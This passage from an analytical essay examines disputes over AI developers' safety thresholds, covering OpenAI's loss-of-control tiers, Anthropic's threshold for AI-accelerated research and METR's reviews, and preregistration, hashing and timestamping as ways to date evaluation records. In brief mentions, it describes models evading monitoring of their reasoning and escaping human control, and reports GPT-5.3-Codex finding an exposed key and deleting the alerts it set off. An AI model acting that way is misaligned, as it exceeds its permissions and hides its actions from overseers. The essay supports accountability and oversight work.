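The missing tiers therefore leave readers knowing least about loss of control. A model reaches Tier 2 if, among other things, it can reliably avoid detection across a variety of tests, including by evading monitoring of its written reasoning. At Tier 3, even close monitoring cannot reliably rule out that the model is escaping human control. The Preparedness Framework has no equivalent rating, so a reader who knows that Astra is Critical for cybersecurity still doesn't know whether OpenAI thinks Astra could hide its behaviour from the people supervising it.

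OpenAI may have assigned a loss-of-control tier without publishing it, assessed the risk in some other way because it thought the tiers impracticable, or not assessed the risk at all. A system card that doesn't mention the tiers is consistent with all three. The model reports that OpenAI prepares under the framework, or the advisory group's papers, could show which of these happened. A signed and reliably dated loss-of-control assessment from before Astra's release would rebut the charge that OpenAI never made one. Whether OpenAI also had to publish the tier would still depend on the meaning of "details".

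In February, the critics treated the Preparedness Framework as the document that SB 53 obliged OpenAI to follow. The new governance framework repeats that document's definition of Critical as Tier 3 but omits its promise to halt development. OpenAI says the two documents together describe its practices, so critics could argue that the older promises still bind it. A court might have to decide which document OpenAI must follow under SB 53 before it could consider what "hardened" means.

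### What a perfect record would leave open

An investigator with every transcript, score and message about GPT-5.3-Codex, all unaltered and correctly dated, would know what the model had done in each test and what the advisory group had thought about it. They would still have to decide whether a phrase in the risk column limits a duty in the safeguards column. Similarly, an equally complete record on the Hugging Face models could describe every system they entered without establishing how many systems count as "many".

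Even with a numerical threshold, people can agree on a model's score and still dispute whether the threshold applies. Gallagher describes a rule that xAI adopted in August 2025, under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding.

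Loose wording is common in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, the highest was Anthropic's 34%, and the study found many aspects "missing or under-specified". Some vagueness is hard to avoid when a company describes abilities that no model yet has. But before it tests a model, a developer could publish examples of what would and would not meet each definition, so that it has less room to choose a convenient reading afterwards.

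Someone other than the developer could also write the definitions. Gallagher points to financial accounting in the United States, where a nonprofit board overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission sets the standards, so companies don't write the rules that auditors check them against. AI has no equivalent body, and no independent body settles such disputes before a model is released.

No court or regulator has publicly ruled on any of the three accusations, and for now OpenAI acts on its own reading of its thresholds. In February, the California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In August, state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI that it "may have violated" state and federal law, and mentioned consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. Their letter began an inquiry but did not find that OpenAI had broken the law.

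## Disputes over private evidence: Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

OpenAI and its critics largely agreed on what its models had done and argued about the wording of its policy. Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research includes a number, which should make it easier to apply, but the company controls nearly all the evidence because most of it concerns unreleased models and the daily work of its staff.

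Anthropic set the threshold to warn of a feedback loop, usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI). If its models do much of the work of building their successors, each new model arrives sooner and speeds up work on the next. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each round also leaves less time to check a new model before staff start using it to build another.

### Twice the normal speed

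Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in August 2026 set the threshold for AI-accelerated research at "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress", as quoted in the blog post *AI hallucinating misleading information*. Anthropic reaches this threshold when AI speeds up its research enough to achieve in one year what would have taken two at the pre-AI rate.

Anthropic's 2025 policy had two thresholds for AI research. A model met the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely for Anthropic. It met the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic explained this as effective training compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, growing as much in one year as it would in two at the average 2018–2024 rate. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and its first Risk Report considered whether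 a model could automate research in any of several key fields. The second, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, lists an updated threshold for automating AI research among the changes since February. A finding of "not reached" in February therefore concerns a somewhat different threshold from the same finding in August.

To apply the number, someone has to decide how fast progress was before AI helped with it, although programmers were already using AI tools in 2024. They also have to decide whether to count the whole speed-up, including any part due to a hiring spree, or only the part due to AI.

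The date of crossing matters because Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal by then, and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. Whether the policy firmly binds the company is debatable. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls it a plan of action and "not a set of commitments". If that is right, a late determination would hide a missed target more than a broken promise. However, California law still requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

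### Sixteen members of staff

Benchmarks could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 met the threshold, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff in February 2026. Five initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". After asking follow-up questions, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

METR reviewed this part of the report with access to some non-public material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted this as a no, but the accurate summary was 15 negative answers and one blank.

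One blank answer out of 16 is a small error and may well have been an oversight. But Anthropic had reported unanimity, which is more reassuring than a large majority, and readers could not tell from the public total that an answer was missing.

Asking people what they meant can clear up honest misunderstandings. But if a company asks only those who gave worrying answers, the number of worrying answers can fall but can't rise. Staff who chose "unlikely" might also have misread the question, so a fair follow-up would have gone to all 16.

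"Unlikely" was also the lowest answer on the scale, so a researcher could choose it whether they saw a 1% or a 30% chance that the model met the threshold. If all 16 had seen a serious chance of 30%, Anthropic would still have recorded unanimous agreement that the model was unlikely to have met it. METR recommended finer response options, a larger sample and different framing.

The sample was small even for finding out what staff thought. Suppose Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and all of them had answered no. That would still happen about one time in 20 if 17% of all staff would have answered yes. A bigger survey would fix this, but the more serious problem is that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them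 about 20% faster.

METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before fully automating it. A model that can't replace a single researcher might still double the pace of the researchers it helps, and a survey about replacement wouldn't measure this.

### Evidence that came after the release

METR wrote two versions of its review and announced them in May (METR, 2026). The original assesses the report as METR received it. The updated version covers changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public text. METR recommends the original, and both versions have an appendix on how they differ. Keeping both was a good decision, because a reader with only the updated review would have had little idea of what Anthropic had first relied on.

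METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. METR's own tests indicated that the model couldn't do the necessary research, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any key field.

By then the model had been out for three months. The later evidence supports the claim that Opus 4.6 lacked the capability in February, but it can't show that Anthropic had adequate grounds for saying so at the time. The absence of public reports is also weaker evidence about AI research than about other fields, because a developer that had automated its own research might not disclose it.

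This sort of confirmation depends on release, because thousands of outsiders can try a public model and notice what it can't do. By the summer of 2026, only Anthropic's staff used its most capable models, so outsiders couldn't check them this way.

### The public and private versions of the August report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it covers the period to 15 July and discloses Model 2, an unreleased model that the company had no plans to ship. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low. A reader writing on 15 August in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) thought it did so "with noticeably less conviction" than before because its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning models now scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish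 between them.

In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low. It added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

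The public sentence is defensible as a best guess, because if the central estimate is below two and probably errs on the high side, the true figure is more likely to be below two than above it. But the sentence left out the uncertainty. A reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" might reasonably have pictured a speed-up of 1.3 or 1.5, some way below the threshold.

The two versions also show that two reasonable standards of proof can lead to opposite conclusions from the same evidence. OpenAI treats a model as having reached High when the company can't rule that out. By that standard, Anthropic's private wording would have been enough to treat the threshold as crossed, since a company that finds something plausible hasn't ruled it out. Anthropic instead reported its best estimate.

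METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This is hard to dispute, because nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

The report also came out a month after the last day it covers. If the pace was exactly 1.97 on 15 July and had been rising steadily since the previous October, it would have reached two on about 24 July, three weeks before Anthropic published the words "not yet".

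On 5 November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold". These findings are compatible because doubling the speed of research isn't a catastrophe in itself, and an early warning is supposed to come while the danger is still small. METR did not conclude that the models had crossed the threshold, or that Anthropic's public claim was false.

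Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's technical staff, went further. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes her as saying that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already, based on her reading of METR's work and Anthropic's policy. She was describing the situation in November, when Anthropic had newer models, so her comment doesn't settle whether it had crossed the threshold by July.

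### Measuring the pace

METR published a second document the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, under terms that let the company redact anything not already public.

The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score so that old and new models can be compared on the same scale. When each model's score is plotted against its date, the slope of the line through the points is the pace of improvement. For a model that Anthropic never released, a useful date is the day it became available to most employees. Only the company's records contain that date, and an earlier or later one would change the slope.

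Since October 2025, the line has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Treating that interval as a spread of likely values gives very roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is above two. The interval is too narrow, however, because it accounts only for error in the models' scores. Brinsa reports that different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Most of the team judged that the pace in October 2026 was probably about double that of March 2024 to October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them.

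Anthropic had meanwhile published its own estimates. According to thezvi, the estimate in the company's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 was at least 1.5, so the true value could be on either side of the threshold. The estimate in the card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

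| Where the estimate appeared | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| August Risk Report, public version | Less than 2 |
| August Risk Report, private version | Just below 2, though above 2 is "plausible" |
| Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 |
| METR's assessment, 5 November | 1.9 on the index; about 2 overall |

Even knowing that the speed-up was exactly 1.9 times wouldn't settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. The increase over the old pace is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. If only the effect of AI counts, the speed-up is about 1.7 times, which is short of a doubling.

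The choice of baseline could push the figure the other way. The threshold refers to progress before AI assistance, but METR's comparison period runs to October 2025, when Anthropic's researchers already had capable coding assistants. If those assistants made progress 10% faster during that period, a pace 1.9 times that period's would be about 2.1 times the unassisted pace. But METR warned that the company's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speed-up.

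Some of the larger published figures measure individual productivity, not the speed of the company as a whole. In informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. But individuals could be 12 times as productive while the company only doubles its speed, because people finish some tasks sooner and still have to wait for training runs. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster and doesn't speed up the other 45%, the whole takes 0.55/12 + 0.45, or about half the original time.

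Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. All his models implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. If he is right, that doubling came before 15 July. His calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. Colleagues at METR disagree with him, and he notes that only Claude checked his mathematics. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also does not take an earlier fourfold figure from Anthropic literally. The threshold is about how fast models improve, and a researcher can produce twice as much without the models improving twice as fast.

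### Why nobody can name the day

METR could have read every file at Anthropic and still not known the day the pace doubled, because a pace has to be measured over a period of time. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic's index had been rising by about 15.5 points a year. Double that pace is 31 points a year and 1.9 times is about 29.5, so after a full year the two would differ by only about 1.5 points. If each model's score could easily be off by one point, a pace calculated from two scores a year apart would have a typical error of 1.4 points a year, almost as large as the difference. With scores six months apart, the error would be 2.8 points a year. Using more models reduces the error, but Anthropic finishes only a few new ones a year.

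Analysts also have to choose where the faster period begins. When Anthropic scored Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026, it published the trend with two starting points. The pace had risen by a factor of 1.86 starting from Opus 4.5 and 4.28 starting from Opus 4.6, so the same scores put the company either just short of a doubling or far beyond one. The higher figure depends heavily on a single jump of about eight points in two months, and in April nobody could tell whether that jump was a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

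Later models help to show whether the change was lasting or a one-off jump. The Indian Express reports that training finished in July for Model 2, in August–September for Model 3 and in September–October for Model 4. METR found that the newer models made a lasting change look more likely. Some of the best evidence about July therefore didn't exist until after Anthropic published its report in August.

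A simple model shows how widely the possible dates are spread. In it, the pace is normal on 1 October 2025 and rises linearly for a year, ending somewhere in the range that METR said wouldn't surprise it.

| Pace on 1 October 2026 | Pace on 15 July 2026 | When the pace reaches 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | Early 2029, if the trend continues |
| 1.9 | 1.71 | November 2026, if the trend continues |
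| 2.0 | 1.79 | 1 October 2026 |
| 2.5 | 2.18 | 1 June 2026 |
| 3.0 | 2.57 | 1 April 2026 |

In this model, Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July only if the October pace was above about 2.3, which is well within METR's range. The straight line is a guess. In METR's main calculation, the pace instead changes once, in October 2025, and then stays constant. If that is right and the true figure is two or more, the pace doubled in the autumn of 2025, nine months before the date in dispute. METR thought that causes other than AI were probably important then, so a threshold that counts only the effect of AI would still have been crossed later.

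An honest company could therefore deny in August that it had crossed the threshold and discover in November that it had. Outsiders could mistake this for late dating. To tell the two apart, an investigator would have to find out what the evidence available on a given day supported and who had seen it. Although the private August report can't show when the pace doubled, it helps with this because it shows that Anthropic already considered a doubling plausible when it wrote the report.

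A developer could avoid part of the problem by tying its safeguards to a calculation instead of to the crossing itself. For instance, it could say in advance that they start on the day its central estimate first reaches two, or on the day the upper end of the interval does. Someone could look up either date. With an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, only the second rule would already have required the safeguards.

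### Anthropic's defence of the redactions

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded to METR's findings the day they came out. As Responsible Scaling Officer, he is one of the two people who make the company's capability determinations. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but "it's hard to say exactly how much".

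He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he said the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still weighing, though he thought the company had made the right call.

The argument about a roadmap is serious, but it applies much more to methods than to results. If a particular training method doubled the pace of research, publishing it would probably spread the acceleration to every competitor within months. A sentence putting Anthropic's central estimate just below two would teach a competitor very little about how to speed up its research. Anthropic had the right to redact that estimate from METR's review and let it stand in November, so it is difficult to see what harm it would have done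 in the public report in August.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's report of about 100 pages, including its analysis of what might slow further progress. The reasoning behind the 80% estimate is mostly missing too. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of rapid self-improvement who thought that METR's report "is missing too much". Cotra, who is far more alarmed, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

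Fuller publication would probably have narrowed the disagreement without ending it. Researchers at METR and Anthropic had seen the redacted material and were still unsure how to interpret it. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, and one thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR's view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as more data arrived.

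Anthropic also deserves some credit for making this dispute public. It invited METR in, shared more than METR had expected, and allowed it to publish a finding that cast doubt on Anthropic's own. Outsiders can compare Anthropic's private doubts with its public claim only because it gave METR this access. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary that is often critical of the company, thezvi was grateful for "a lot of new information, some of it rather alarming" that Anthropic didn't have to disclose.

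In his post of 5 November, McCandlish promised Anthropic would share its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands against the Responsible Scaling Policy. To answer the question about July, Anthropic would need to state which baseline it uses, whether it counts speed-ups with other causes, and when its staff first thought a factor of two was plausible.

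## Committing in advance: registered test plans, hashes and timestamps

METR and Anthropic would have had less to argue about if Anthropic had said in advance which baseline it would use and whether a speed-up from hiring counted. A developer can prevent such arguments by registering a test plan, which scientists call preregistration. Before seeing any results, the developer writes down how it will run and judge the test, and gives the plan to someone who will keep a dated copy.

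In the invented case of the three March runs, which scored 52%, 71% and 55%, the company left out the 71%. It could have registered a plan like this one beforehand:

| What the plan fixes | Invented entry | What the company can no longer do unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The checkpoint saved on 1 March | Substitute a weaker checkpoint |
| Test version and settings | Version 2.1, with all the tools | Take tools away |
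| Number of runs | Three, on 3, 4 and 5 March; every run that starts counts | Drop the 71% |
| Unclear results | Refusals count as successes; staff keep both results if they rerun a faulty test | Relabel answers to suit the outcome |
| Scoring rule | The highest of the three scores | Switch to the median, 55% |
| Threshold | Experts look more closely at any score above 60% | Raise the limit to 75% |
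| Decision date | 12 March | Leave the finding open until June |

If a registered plan called for three files, a reviewer who received only two would know that one was missing. But a developer could still register a plan to test a weak checkpoint with poor tools, and the reviewer would have to object to the plan itself, preferably before the test.

The entry on the number of runs needs the most care, because staff could start a run, dislike the early scores and abandon it. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which proposes a way to audit AI systems that do research, handles this with an error budget. The evaluator sets a total acceptable risk of a wrong conclusion in advance and gives each audit a share. An audit uses up its share once it starts, even if nobody finishes it. Suppose a developer with the 150-task test described earlier accepts a 5% risk of wrongly clearing a model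 whose true success rate is 50%, and allows itself up to five runs. Each run gets 1%, so only a score of 40% or lower could clear the model, whereas the original rule accepted any score below 45%.

Other proposals would add more background to the record. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that researchers disclose how many prompts they tried before settling on one, and which version of a model they will use to grade open-ended answers. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, calls for the expected performance as well as the decision rules. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) suggests that companies state before training what capability levels they predict. Such a prediction could help in a dispute over dates. If a company predicted in January that its next model would cross a threshold,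 it could hardly claim in September that it had only just considered the possibility.

The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) asks developers to state which results of a dangerous-capability test would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered that interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party.

Under a sensible plan, a developer would promise to conclude "not reached" only by the registered procedure, but would remain free to conclude "reached" on any good evidence. For example, OpenAI's staff hadn't planned for GPT-5.3-Codex to find an exposed key and delete the alerts it had set off, and it would be absurd to ignore such behaviour because it wasn't in the plan.

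### What registration did for clinical trials

Medical researchers have registered trials for decades, which has produced a fair amount of evidence on how well registration works. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, only two (8%) did. The trials' investigators had registered all of the later trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

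A registered trial has to declare its main outcome in advance, which stops researchers from measuring ten things and then presenting the one that worked as the main outcome. Kaplan and Irvin found that 12 of the 25 later trials had a significant positive result on a cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If the researchers had been free to present those results as their main outcomes, between 12 and 14 of the 25 trials would have looked successful, which is about half and close to the earlier rate.

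Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that their study can't prove registration caused the fall. They ruled out one other explanation, that newer trials more often compared drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos, because about 60% of trials used placebos in both periods. But the registered trials were all more recent than the unregistered ones, so anything else that changed around 2000, such as better routine care, could have contributed. They also counted a trial as registered if its entry came before publication, which could be years after the trial began. Their table lists 12 of the 25 later trials as starting before 1997, the year of the law that created the registry. The researchers on those 12 trials can't have registered before they started, but they could still have declared their main outcome before seeing the results.

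A registered plan is also of little use unless someone compares it with the final report. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this in *COMPare* for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They checked whether each published paper reported the outcomes chosen before the trial began. On average, the papers correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes without declaring them as new, an average of more than five per trial. In all, 58 of the 67 trials needed a correction.

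The team wrote to the journals about all 58. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*, rejected every letter they received. The *New England Journal of Medicine* said that any interested reader could compare the documents. The comparison took the team between one and seven hours per trial.

A planned outcome can turn out to be a poor choice, as editors at another journal, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, pointed out when they objected that planning ahead "is not an altar at which to worship". Goldacre and colleagues allowed for this by not counting a change as an error if the paper declared it. They also declared two outcomes that they added to their own study after it began. The same rule would suit AI testing, where staff often discover halfway through that a test is broken. OpenAI roughly followed this rule when it repaired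 its simulated network, reran the scenario and disclosed both steps.

COMPare didn't examine whether the switches changed any trial's conclusion, so its figures measure how often researchers departed from their plans without saying so, but not how often they misled doctors. The figures are still discouraging, because most papers failed the check even though trial registration had legal backing and the journals' support.

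### Registering late

Many researchers register a trial after it has begun, when they may already have seen some results. Trinquart, Dunn and Bourgeois (2018), in *Registration of published randomized trials*, pooled 40 studies covering 8,773 published trials and estimated that 53% were registered. From the studies that checked dates, they estimated that only 20% were registered in advance. The rate was higher in a more recent sample from one specialty. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* covers 362 trials published in journals on digestive and liver diseases between 2017 and 2021, of which 249 (69%) were registered in advance.

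Edits to start dates have made some late trial registrations appear to have been on time. Researchers can't alter the registration date, which the registry records when it receives an entry, but they supply the trial's start date and can edit it. Holst and Carlisle (2024), in *Trials that turn from retrospectively registered to prospectively registered*, analysed 11,908 trials that entered ClinicalTrials.gov in 2015. In 235 of them, the start date was originally before the registration date, and someone later changed it to the same day or afterwards. In 158 cases, the change came after the trial had finished. Holst and Carlisle found published results for 113 of the 235 trials. None of the papers mentioned the change, and 12 stated that the trial had been registered in advance.

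Holst and Carlisle have no proof that anyone did this deliberately, and some of the changes may be corrections. They could find the changes only because the registry keeps every old version of an entry. A registry of AI test plans would also need to keep old versions, and it would have the same weakness. Its records could establish the day a plan arrived, but the date of the first test run would come from the developer.

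That weakness is more serious for AI than for medicine. A drug trial takes years and involves hospitals and patients, so it is hard to run secretly before registration. A developer can test its own model privately over a weekend and register the plan afterwards. In *How to Crack Pre-registration*, Yamada (2018) called this "PARKing", or pre-registering after the results are known, and saw no way for journals or reviewers to detect it. *Campbell’s Law Explains the Replication Crisis* predicts that PARKing will spread wherever researchers earn credit for registering. A regulator that went easier on developers with registered plans would create the same incentive.

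Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way round this. Their concern is researchers who use a language model to label data and adjust the instructions until they get the answer they want. Under their proposal, researchers register their exact method and then apply it to the first suitable model released afterwards. Since that model doesn't exist yet when they register, they can't have already tried the method on it.

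The researchers tested the idea on two tasks whose true answers they knew. One was finding AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, when there should have been none. They tried 11 set-ups, each a set of instructions and settings, on 14 existing models. They then registered the experiment in March 2026 and ran it on six models released later. Across all 20 models, when a set-up gave a false result on one model, it no longer did so on the next about 73% of the time. Seven set-ups gave false results on the last model before the first eligible one released after registration, and six of them did not do so on that new model.

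A developer could adapt this by registering its plan before the training run finishes, when the final checkpoint doesn't exist yet. But it could still rehearse on earlier checkpoints, and a set-up that makes one checkpoint look weak may well do the same to the next. In Thomas and colleagues' experiment, more than a quarter of the misleading set-ups still worked on the next model, even though the two models mostly came from different companies. Consecutive checkpoints of one model are probably more alike, so the protection would probably be weaker.

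### Committing to a document without showing it

A developer may have good reasons not to publish a test plan. The plan might describe how to attack real systems, or its text might end up in the model's training data. The same goes for results. Cryptographers solved this problem long ago with the commitment, a published value that fixes a document without revealing it. It works as follows:

1. Staff finish a record x, such as a test plan or a signed determination.
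2. A computer generates a long random number r, which the company keeps secret.
3. The company computes c = H(r || x). Here || means that r and x are joined end to end, and H is a hash function. A common one, SHA-256, produces a fingerprint of 64 characters.
4. The company publishes c and keeps r and x.
5. Later it reveals r and x. Anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the result is c.

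A good commitment is hiding, which means that nobody can work out x from c. The random number r serves this purpose. Suppose x is the model's name followed by "reached" or "not reached". Without r, a journalist could hash both versions and see which matches. A longer record is no safer if people can guess most of it. A 150-task test has only 151 possible scores, and a laptop could try them all instantly. If r has 256 random bits, the journalist would also have to guess r, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values.

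A commitment must also be binding, meaning that the company can't open c as anything other than the original record. To cheat, the company would need two different inputs with the same hash, called a collision. Nobody has publicly found one for SHA-256, but researchers have produced collisions for two older functions, MD5 and SHA-1, which are therefore unsafe for this purpose. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) formalizes this argument by proving that anyone who could produce two different events that both pass the check against a single piece of evidence could also find collisions in the hash function. The paper's scheme hashes records without adding a random number, so it is binding but wouldn't hide a record that people could guess.

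The length of r has to be fixed in advance. Otherwise, a company that commits to r followed by "not reached" could later claim that "not" was the last part of r and that the record was only "reached". The hash would still match because the joined text is identical. With r fixed at 32 bytes, everyone knows where the record begins.

None of this makes a record true. If staff alter a transcript before they hash it, the commitment protects the altered version.

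### Who vouches for the date

A commitment fixes the content of a record, but the date needs separate evidence. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026), a paper on when a model can safely stop reasoning early, describes a plan that the research team hashed in its own code repository but did not deposit with an outside registry. The team may have been honest, but anyone who controls a repository can rewrite its history, including the dates. Yamada similarly notes that people can change the timestamps on data files by resetting the computer's clock.

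The usual solution is a timestamping authority, an outside organisation that certifies that it held a hash at a particular time. Under the internet standard RFC 3161, the company sends only the hash, so the authority never sees the document. The authority returns a signed token containing the hash and the time, which anyone with the authority's public key can check years later.

People who rely on the token have to trust the authority's clock and its honesty. A dishonest authority, or a thief with its signing key, could issue a token with last year's date. In 1991 the cryptographers Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed a remedy in which each certificate includes the hash of the one before it, forming a chain. To insert a false certificate for last March, the authority would have to recreate every later certificate, and these would not match the originals its other customers already hold.

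Public anchoring extends this to people who aren't customers. The authority regularly publishes the latest hash in the chain in something many people keep copies of, such as a newspaper or a public blockchain. To change an old entry undetected, someone would then have to change all those copies too.

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) combines these methods in a design for recording what AI agents do. Each record includes the hash of the previous one, and an outside authority timestamps the chain at intervals. In the European Union, a timestamp from a qualified provider carries a legal presumption of integrity. The system is still being built, and Racioppi reports no test results. He acknowledges that whoever runs it can suppress records before the next timestamp, so the interval has to be short enough for the dispute in question. Weekly timestamps, for example, would do little to show whether a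 company met New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident.

### "No later than" and "no earlier than"

A published hash proves that a record existed by the time the hash was published, but not how long it had existed before then. Proving that a record was completed no earlier than a certain time requires including something in it that nobody could have predicted before then. A photograph of a person holding today's newspaper works this way. For digital records, a convenient source of unpredictable content is a randomness beacon, a public service that issues a new random number at regular intervals. The test that OpenAI built from recent browser flaws has an earliest date for much the same reason.

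Together, the two methods can date a record closely. If a memo contains the beacon's number for noon on 8 June, and an authority timestamped the memo's hash at nine the next morning, staff completed the memo within those 21 hours.

Timestamps are strong protection against backdating. A company that writes a risk assessment on 8 March can't produce a timestamp for it from 1 March. The protection works only if outsiders insist on a timestamp, because without one they may not be able to tell a backdated memo from a genuine one. A beacon number alone doesn't prevent backdating, since the numbers for 1 March remain public and anyone can copy one into a memo a week later.

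Late dating is another matter. Let k be the time when someone at the company first knew about a capability, w the time when staff finished the memo about it, and p the time when the company published the memo's hash. Nobody can write down a finding before knowing it, so

k ≤ w ≤ p

The timestamp fixes p, and a beacon number sets the earliest possible value of w, but neither sets an earliest value for k. If staff learned of the capability on 12 May and the company wants to claim they learned of it on 8 June, it can write a memo on 8 June, include that day's beacon number and have the hash timestamped. Every check will succeed. The beacon number could even mislead a careless reader into taking proof that the memo was new as proof that the finding was also new.

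| What the company did | What it claims | Timestamped hash | Beacon number in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote an assessment on 8 March | It wrote it on 1 March | Exposes the claim, if outsiders insist on a timestamp | Doesn't help |
| Learned of a capability on 12 May | It learned on 8 June | Doesn't help | Doesn't help |
| Tested the model, then registered the plan | It registered first | Doesn't help | Helps if the number decided which tasks the model received |

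The last row of the table suggests a better use for a beacon. Suppose a developer has a pool of 1,000 tasks and registers a rule that uses the beacon's next number to select 150 of them. Nobody can have run that exact test beforehand, because nobody knew which tasks it would contain. The developer could still have run all 1,000 privately and have a good idea of the score, so random selection makes PARKing less precise but doesn't prevent it.

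Two practices would make late dating harder, although neither rules it out. The first is to register a deadline for the decision. In the earlier example of a determination whose date moved without forgery, staff tested a model on 20 April and the committee signed on 5 June. If the company had registered a promise to decide within seven days of the test, outsiders who could confirm the test date would see that the decision was 39 days late and could ask why. They still wouldn't know that an engineer had been alarmed on 24 April.

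A developer can also commit to its records on a fixed schedule, without waiting for anyone to decide that they matter. For example, it could publish a hash at noon every day covering everything its test software has written since the previous noon. The transcripts of 20 April would then have an April date, whatever the committee did in June. An investigator who later obtained the transcripts would have a firm date for them, but not for when somebody read them.

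### Committing to both answers

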